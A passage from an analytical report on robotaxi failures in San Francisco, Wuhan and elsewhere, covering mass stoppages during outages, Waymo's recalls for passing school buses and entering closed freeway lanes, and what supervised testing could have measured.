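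Both companies defended stopping as the safe response to uncertainty. Waymo added that its latest software would have let most of its 58 cars keep going or restart without a crew. A Cruise representative had earlier dismissed incidents without injury or retrieval as "nothing burgers", according to ABC7 News' *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco*.

The safety argument is partly right. A car that moves when it should have waited can do far more damage than one blocking a lane, as Cruise's automatic pullover did two months later. But the argument leaves out the risk that a stopped car may create for a patient waiting for an ambulance.

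### Ten cars in North Beach

On August 11, 2023, the day after the commission approved the companies' expansion, about ten Cruise cars stopped on two narrow streets in the North Beach neighborhood. Cruise first blamed a music festival about four miles away for overloading the cellular network.

Cruise gave a different explanation a few days later, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). Cruise said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped to wait for a remote adviser. More people approached it, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders lined up behind it. The cars took about 15 minutes to start moving again. Cruise still acknowledged that limited bandwidth had slowed its remote advisers. Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, replied that, whatever the cause, the remote staff could not communicate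 with the cars in time.

Near the festival itself, Cruise's crews had to move several cars. A police officer drove one out of the way but could not get control of the others, and the street had to close, according to a local report cited by Fortune.

Ten cars would almost never stop together if each failed independently. Cruise's 177 retrievals, at 14 minutes each, add up to about 41 hours over 199 days. If they had happened at random times, two cars would have been waiting at once for only about 11 minutes in total. The cars in North Beach shared a street, a crowd, a network and a pool of remote staff.

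### The power outage of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The timeline combines Waymo (2026), a filing to the state commission, with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's emergency services.

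| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote assistants far exceed the usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
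| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of the later units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its driverless service, and that they worked in smaller outages. In the larger outage it describes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests came faster than the staff could answer them.

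Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the state commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In total, the cars stood still for at least 53 hours. In more than 96 percent of the events, the car then drove on by itself. Crews or first responders moved the cars in the rest.

Waymo cautions that not every stop was at a dark signal and that some were due to congestion or other ordinary traffic conditions. It also says that nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing each stop. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals. It also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this confuses stops with cars, which averaged just under two stops each.

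California's new count of immobilizations would have included at most about 63 of the 1,593 stops, because the other cars drove off by themselves.

It is less clear how long the cars blocked traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to give the durations or the ratio of remote staff to cars.

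SFMTA identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transit, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA says it often cannot separate the cars' effects from the outage's. It also considers its count too low, because staff had more urgent work to do than write reports.

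Emergency crews had trouble getting help too. When a robotaxi is in the way, firefighters try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and may finally get permission to drive it themselves. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed on June 8, 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

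Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At the March hearing, Waymo apologized and described more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

### Why remote assistance fails all at once

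Remote assistance is economical because cars normally need help at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. But during an outage, many cars request the same help at once.

A simple model shows how quickly the wait can grow. The numbers are illustrative, because Waymo has not published its staffing. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help after every hour of driving, and ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request. The assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour and receive about 800, so the cars hardly wait.

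During an outage, each car sends the assistants a request after every ten minutes of driving. The assistants still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 30, so about 600 cars are standing still at any moment.

Twenty assistants would cut the wait to about ten minutes, and roughly 40 would bring it close to zero. Waymo has chosen to shorten the wait by having its cars request help less often, which requires no extra staff but leaves more decisions to the software alone. Suspending the service does not clear the queue immediately, because the cars still have to cross dark intersections to return to base. This may be why the city's reports peaked after 5:55 p.m.

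### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

The largest stoppage of 2026 involved Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, that police blamed a "system failure", and that nobody was injured.

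*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to the cars losing their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which made them stop where they were. Several were then hit from behind. One rider spent nearly two hours on an elevated road and could not get effective help through the emergency button or the car's phone. If this account is right, Wuhan's was a worse kind of failure than San Francisco's, because the fault that stopped the cars also cut them off from remote help.

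Baidu had still not published the cause of the outage when it resumed service in parts of Wuhan's outer districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). China had suspended new licenses for driverless cars after the outage, and San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that authorizations resumed in July. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with its onboard system.

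On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got caught in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and needed a tow truck. Waymo blamed the congestion. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the dead cars blocked traffic for hours. Human drivers sat in the same jam, but a driver with a low battery can leave early or pull off the road.

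A rate per million miles is a poor measure of stoppages caused by server faults or power outages. Baidu's cars had driven more than 240 million kilometers (about 150 million miles) without a driver by mid-2026. But 100 cars on the road for one evening cover 100 times as many miles as one car and are still exposed to only one evening of possible faults and outages. Adding cars makes each stoppage larger without giving the company much more experience with them.

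### What supervised testing could have measured

During supervised testing, a company could have estimated how long each car would have blocked the road if the safety driver had not taken over. When a car stopped and asked for help on a clear road, the driver could have waited while the company timed the remote assistant. On a busy street, the driver could have driven on while an assistant worked through the recorded scene as if the car were still there. If the assistant could not resolve the problem, the company could have added the time a crew would need to arrive. The total, in minutes of blocked road per thousand miles, would have been far more informative than the number of disengagements.

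The same approach could have predicted much of what happened in December 2025. By driving a few supervised cars through a small outage, engineers can measure how often the software asks for confirmation at a dark signal. They can then multiply that rate by the planned number of cars and the number of signals each car crosses in an hour to estimate the number of requests per hour. Waymo had already driven through smaller outages without a safety driver, so it probably had the necessary data. But an engineer had to ask what would happen if several hundred cars met dark signals at the same time, and driving more test miles would not have prompted anyone to ask that.

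A lost connection is even easier to stage. A company can cut the link to a group of test cars and see which ones stop in the road, with a safety driver in each car ready to move it. It can also leave cars idling in a simulated traffic jam until their batteries run low. SFMTA now wants the state to require companies to rehearse emergencies with local agencies, on the road if the agencies ask.

Supervised tests are much less useful for predicting how the public treats an empty car. People may be less willing to slash the tires of a car with someone in the driver's seat, and a pedestrian who stands in front of it will soon have to deal with the driver. The tests also could not have shown how many times a city's dispatchers would call a company's hotline during an emergency, because a firefighter can tell a safety driver to move the car.

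## Which driving errors came to light only through driverless service?

Some driverless cars stopped and blocked the road, while others kept going when they should have stopped. They drove past school buses with flashing red lights, toward flood water, and between the cones around closed freeway lanes. Most of these errors ended without a collision, so they don't appear in crash rates. Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA are the main public record of them.

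Waymo filed at least eight recalls of its driving system between February 2024 and November 2026.

| Filed | Error | Vehicles | Events listed | What exposed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 16, 2024 | Hit a pickup that was on tow at an angle | 444 | 2 contacts with one pickup | The contacts | New software by January 12, 2024 |
| June 10, 2024 | Hit a utility pole | 672 | 1 collision | The collision | New software and map by June 6, 2024 |
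| May 12, 2025 | Hit gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Waymo's internal reviews, then a federal investigation | New software by December 26, 2024 |
| December 10, 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Waymo's monitoring, bus cameras and news video | New software by November 17, 2025 |
| May 6, 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flood water | 3,791 | 1 event | The event | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
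| June 12, 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | The entries | New software by June 29, 2026 |
| November 19, 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries | The entries | No final remedy; cars stay off freeways |
| November 19, 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | 1 collision | The collision | New software by November 6, 2026 |

In the six filings from before November 2026, Waymo estimated that every recalled vehicle had the defect. The vehicle counts therefore rose as the fleet grew and do not show how many cars made the mistake.

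Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, draws on the new recall documents and puts the November recalls at 4,488 vehicles. Hale (2026) gives the same number in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the number in the June filing.

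None of the six earlier filings includes results from supervised testing. Whether testing could have exposed an error depends on how often supervised cars would have met the situation, what the safety driver would have done, and whether an engineer reviewing the takeover would have recognized a safety failure.

### A towed truck, a pole, gates and flood water

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind mispredicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (NHTSA, 2024), describes both collisions as low in severity and the situation as exceptionally rare.

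The two contacts count as one encounter. Waymo's researchers had counted 7.1 million driverless miles by about that time. If such an encounter happens once every 7.1 million miles, the chance of at least one in the 6.1 million supervised miles of 2019 is 58 percent. But a single event gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance runs from 2 to 99 percent.

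A safety driver would have braked or steered around the pickup. A replay without the takeover would then have shown the car hitting the pickup, because the pickup would have stayed on its course whatever the car behind it did. The takeover would therefore probably have counted as a safety failure.

It is less clear whether the error behind a collision with a utility pole came to light only through driverless service. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide. The pole stood inside the road's boundaries with no hard edge on the map separating it from the driving surface, the software gave it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid.

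Waymo had driven between 7.1 million and 50 million driverless miles by then, so one crash into a pole implies an 11 to 58 percent chance of encountering the problem in 6.1 million miles. A safety driver would have braked before hitting the pole. If the replay did not check for fixed objects, the driver's takeover would have looked like a precaution in an alley.

Waymo's errors with gates and chains probably would have come to light without driverless service. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo states that it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement through its internal safety processes, and that software updates were in progress when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. Some of the incidents in that investigation happened with a test driver on board.

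NHTSA had cited seven collisions with gates and chains from December 2022 to April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more to the agency, the last in December 2024. The fleet drove about 49 million driverless miles in those two years, roughly 3 million per collision. At that rate, the chance of at least one such collision in 6.1 million miles without intervention would be 86 percent. Waymo filed the recall to meet its reporting obligations, more than four months after finishing the update and at least a year after learning of the problem.

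The flood recall is based on one event on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

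The supervised miles of 2019 exclude driving in heavy rain, so they offered little chance of encountering deep water. On other supervised drives, a safety driver would have stopped before reaching the flood. The replay would then have shown the car driving slowly along an empty road without touching anyone. An engineer would have recognized the danger only from the safety driver's explanation or the video.

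The same gap affects one of the November 2026 recalls. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer and the car ended up in a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Supervised cars must have met officers directing traffic, but seldom one who was obstructed at the wrong moment. A safety driver would have remembered the officer and kept the car still. A replay of that takeover would have shown a collision if traffic was crossing ahead, but on a quiet street it would have shown the car crossing the junction safely.

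### The school-bus error

Drivers in Texas and Georgia must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is extended. On September 22, 2025, a bus in Atlanta was letting students off when a Waymo car approached from a side street. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students, and down its left side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a news report and opened an investigation on October 17. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were driving about 2 million more each week.

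Waymo traced the error to a software update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The update, which was released on August 20, 2025, and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. The report describes a remedy that prioritizes staying stopped for a bus's signals over moving out of its way.

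Waymo's monitoring flagged a September 22 event in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. In October, its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo released a fix outside its normal schedule.

The filing lists 12 citations connected with the error, the last on November 14. At 2 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles between mid-September and that date. That is one citation every 1.4 million miles. The true rate of violations was higher, because a car gets a ticket only if a police officer or a camera catches it.

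| Miles driven on the August 2025 release | Chance of at least one violation, at one per 1.4 million miles |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (California's minimum for a test phase) | 3.5% |
| 2 million (one week of Waymo's driverless service) | 76% |
| 4.3 million | 95% |
| 6.1 million (Waymo's supervised miles near Phoenix in 2019) | 99% |

Supervised driving in 2019 could not have revealed this error, because Waymo introduced it six years later. Only tests of the August release could have exposed it, and the filing does not give the number of supervised miles, if any, that Waymo drove with that release. An update can bring back the risks of an early test program, but across a fleet of thousands of cars and after far fewer test miles.

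Driving more miles is also an inefficient way to look for this error. School buses are common on weekday mornings and afternoons but rare at other times, so a company could learn more from a few hundred approaches to parked school buses on a closed course than from a million miles of driving at all hours.

A safety driver would have braked as soon as the car began to creep past the stopped bus. A replay without the takeover would usually show the car passing without hitting anyone, so a test based on contact would count the takeover among the 99.9 percent of disengagements that prevented no contact. Waymo also tracked compliance with traffic rules, and checking the replays for rule violations could have caught this one. Its engineers eventually found the fault in much the same way, by monitoring how often its cars passed stopped buses.

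### The incidents after the fix

Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, kept its own count and had documented 19 violations by November 20, 2025. In one, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology, a Waymo car drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students were getting on and off buses.

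Topka (2025) asked in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. The email went to Matthew Schwall, lead author of the 2020 paper on Waymo's supervised testing and now the company's director of safety and incident management. Waymo declined to suspend service and said its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

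But the violations continued. On December 1, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for almost a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. It was the 20th citation of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. By mid-January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

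Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Waymo's explanation would not cover any that happened before the August release, but the report does not give individual dates.

The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents and has described one from January 12, 2026, in detail. The car had improved but still passed the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) recounts that the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

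A safety driver would have seen the stop arms through the windshield and kept the car stopped. Supervised testing could have exposed the remote assistant's mistake only if Waymo had still let the assistant answer and recorded the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed that bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses like this before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives no figure for comparison.

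On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that the agency will examine why most of the incidents happened after the software fix. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

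The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for two months, whereas the corrected software had been on the road for almost a year, including about eight months when schools were in session. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout and the weekly rate never changed, about 80 percent would have come after the fix, and fleet growth would have raised that share. A share of 55 percent would therefore suggest a large improvement, while 95 percent would suggest none.

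NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after Waymo finished the update implies many more incidents than the two school districts had made public. Most of Austin's 24 violations happened before then, so there must have been a good number of others later in 2026, in other cities, or in Waymo's confidential reports. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Even if no violations have happened since then, its cars kept passing stopped school buses for some months after the company declared the problem solved.

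A separate federal investigation concerns a crash on January 23, 2026, in which a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA reports that the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. No school bus was involved, and none of the eight recalls addresses the crash.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo first tested on freeways with safety drivers, then began giving its employees driverless freeway rides around Phoenix in early 2024. It opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*.

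Five months later, on April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign announcing a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff dealt with closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car had behaved erratically as it neared a merge.

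Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to issue a recall. Its amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes for the errors: the software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and sometimes gave priority to avoiding another hazard. The second resembles the school-bus error, in which the software also followed one sensible rule at the expense of a more important one.

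The remedy made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a closure, and improved how it tracked planned closures. Freeway driving resumed on June 25.

The new software did not end the problem. According to Rivers, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9. The California DMV says three construction-zone entries happened near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On November 10, another car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

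On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The following week Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. It filed the second freeway recall on November 19 and was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

Testing with safety drivers could have exposed this error. Freeway construction is common, so supervised cars had almost certainly driven near closures. A safety driver would have read the sign and stayed out, or steered away from the cones, and would have known exactly why. A written note of the reason would have made the error obvious to anyone who read it. But the company could also have logged the takeover as a route correction. In a replay, the car would have passed between the cones and continued along an empty lane, and the simulator would have recorded no contact.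 Because Waymo reported to the state only disengagements that ended badly in simulation, a takeover like this might never have reached the public record.

The filings do not give freeway mileage, so a rate per mile cannot be calculated. Such a rate would be misleading anyway, because the entries came in clusters, with the 13 in the June filing falling on three days. When one car misreads a closure, other cars with the same software are likely to misread it too, until the company notices or the road reopens.

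A better measure is the number of different closures the cars have encountered. Suppose the software fails at one closure in 100. After k different closures, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^k, which reaches 95 percent at about k = 300. Driving past one well-marked closure 300 times would not be enough, because the car would probably handle it correctly every time. The Phoenix zones were planned in advance, so Waymo could have sent supervised cars to similar closures night after night and let each car commit to a lane before the safety driver stepped in.

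### Were the errors rare, harmless and fixed?

Waymo's defense of its record is reasonable for some of these errors. The company said its encounter with the towed truck was very unlikely, and The Machine Record reports that Waymo presented the November recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety. None of the collisions with the truck, the pole, the gates or the chains injured anyone. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after they hit the truck and finished within about a month. None of the later recalls concerns towed vehicles or poles. Waymo can correct every car after a mistake like these, whereas only the driver involved learns from a human driver's mistake. Waymo's cars also have far fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers.

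The lack of harm so far is weaker evidence of safety for the school bus violations and the freeway entries. Waymo listed 24 entries into closed freeway areas in the two recalls, all without a collision. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the risk that the next entry ends in a collision could still be as high as about 12 percent. The real uncertainty is greater, because cars that enter the same closure on the same night face similar conditions. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 33 school bus violations by January 2026, none of which is known to have injured a child, so the upper limit on the risk of such an injury is about 9 percent per violation. The actual risks may be far lower. But construction workers on a freeway and children crossing in front of a bus have little protection if a car's other safeguards fail, and closures and stop arms exist so that people don't have to rely on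 those safeguards.

An error that is rare per mile can still happen often in a large fleet. At 2 million miles a week, one school-bus citation every 1.4 million miles meant about three every two weeks. Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 cars is more than four times the number it recalled in November 2026. If mileage per car stayed the same, an error would have to become less than a quarter as frequent per mile to keep the weekly number from rising.

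The claim that Waymo fixed the errors across its fleet has the weakest support. Its cars passed school buses after the correction, and entered closed freeway lanes after both the April restrictions and the June software update. Each fix may have worked against the particular cause Waymo had found, since the failures differed. The Phoenix cars missed ramp signs, the Bay Area cars drove between cones, and the Austin car in January stopped correctly before a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Even so, a car that passes a school bus's stop arm endangers families whether or not the cause is new.

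Fleet-wide updates can also spread errors quickly, as well as fixes. The August 2025 release spread the school-bus error to most of Waymo's cars in about four weeks, and the company removed it about eight weeks after the first known event. The November freeway recall covers the whole driverless fleet, and until Waymo has a remedy, the only protection is to keep all those cars off the freeway.
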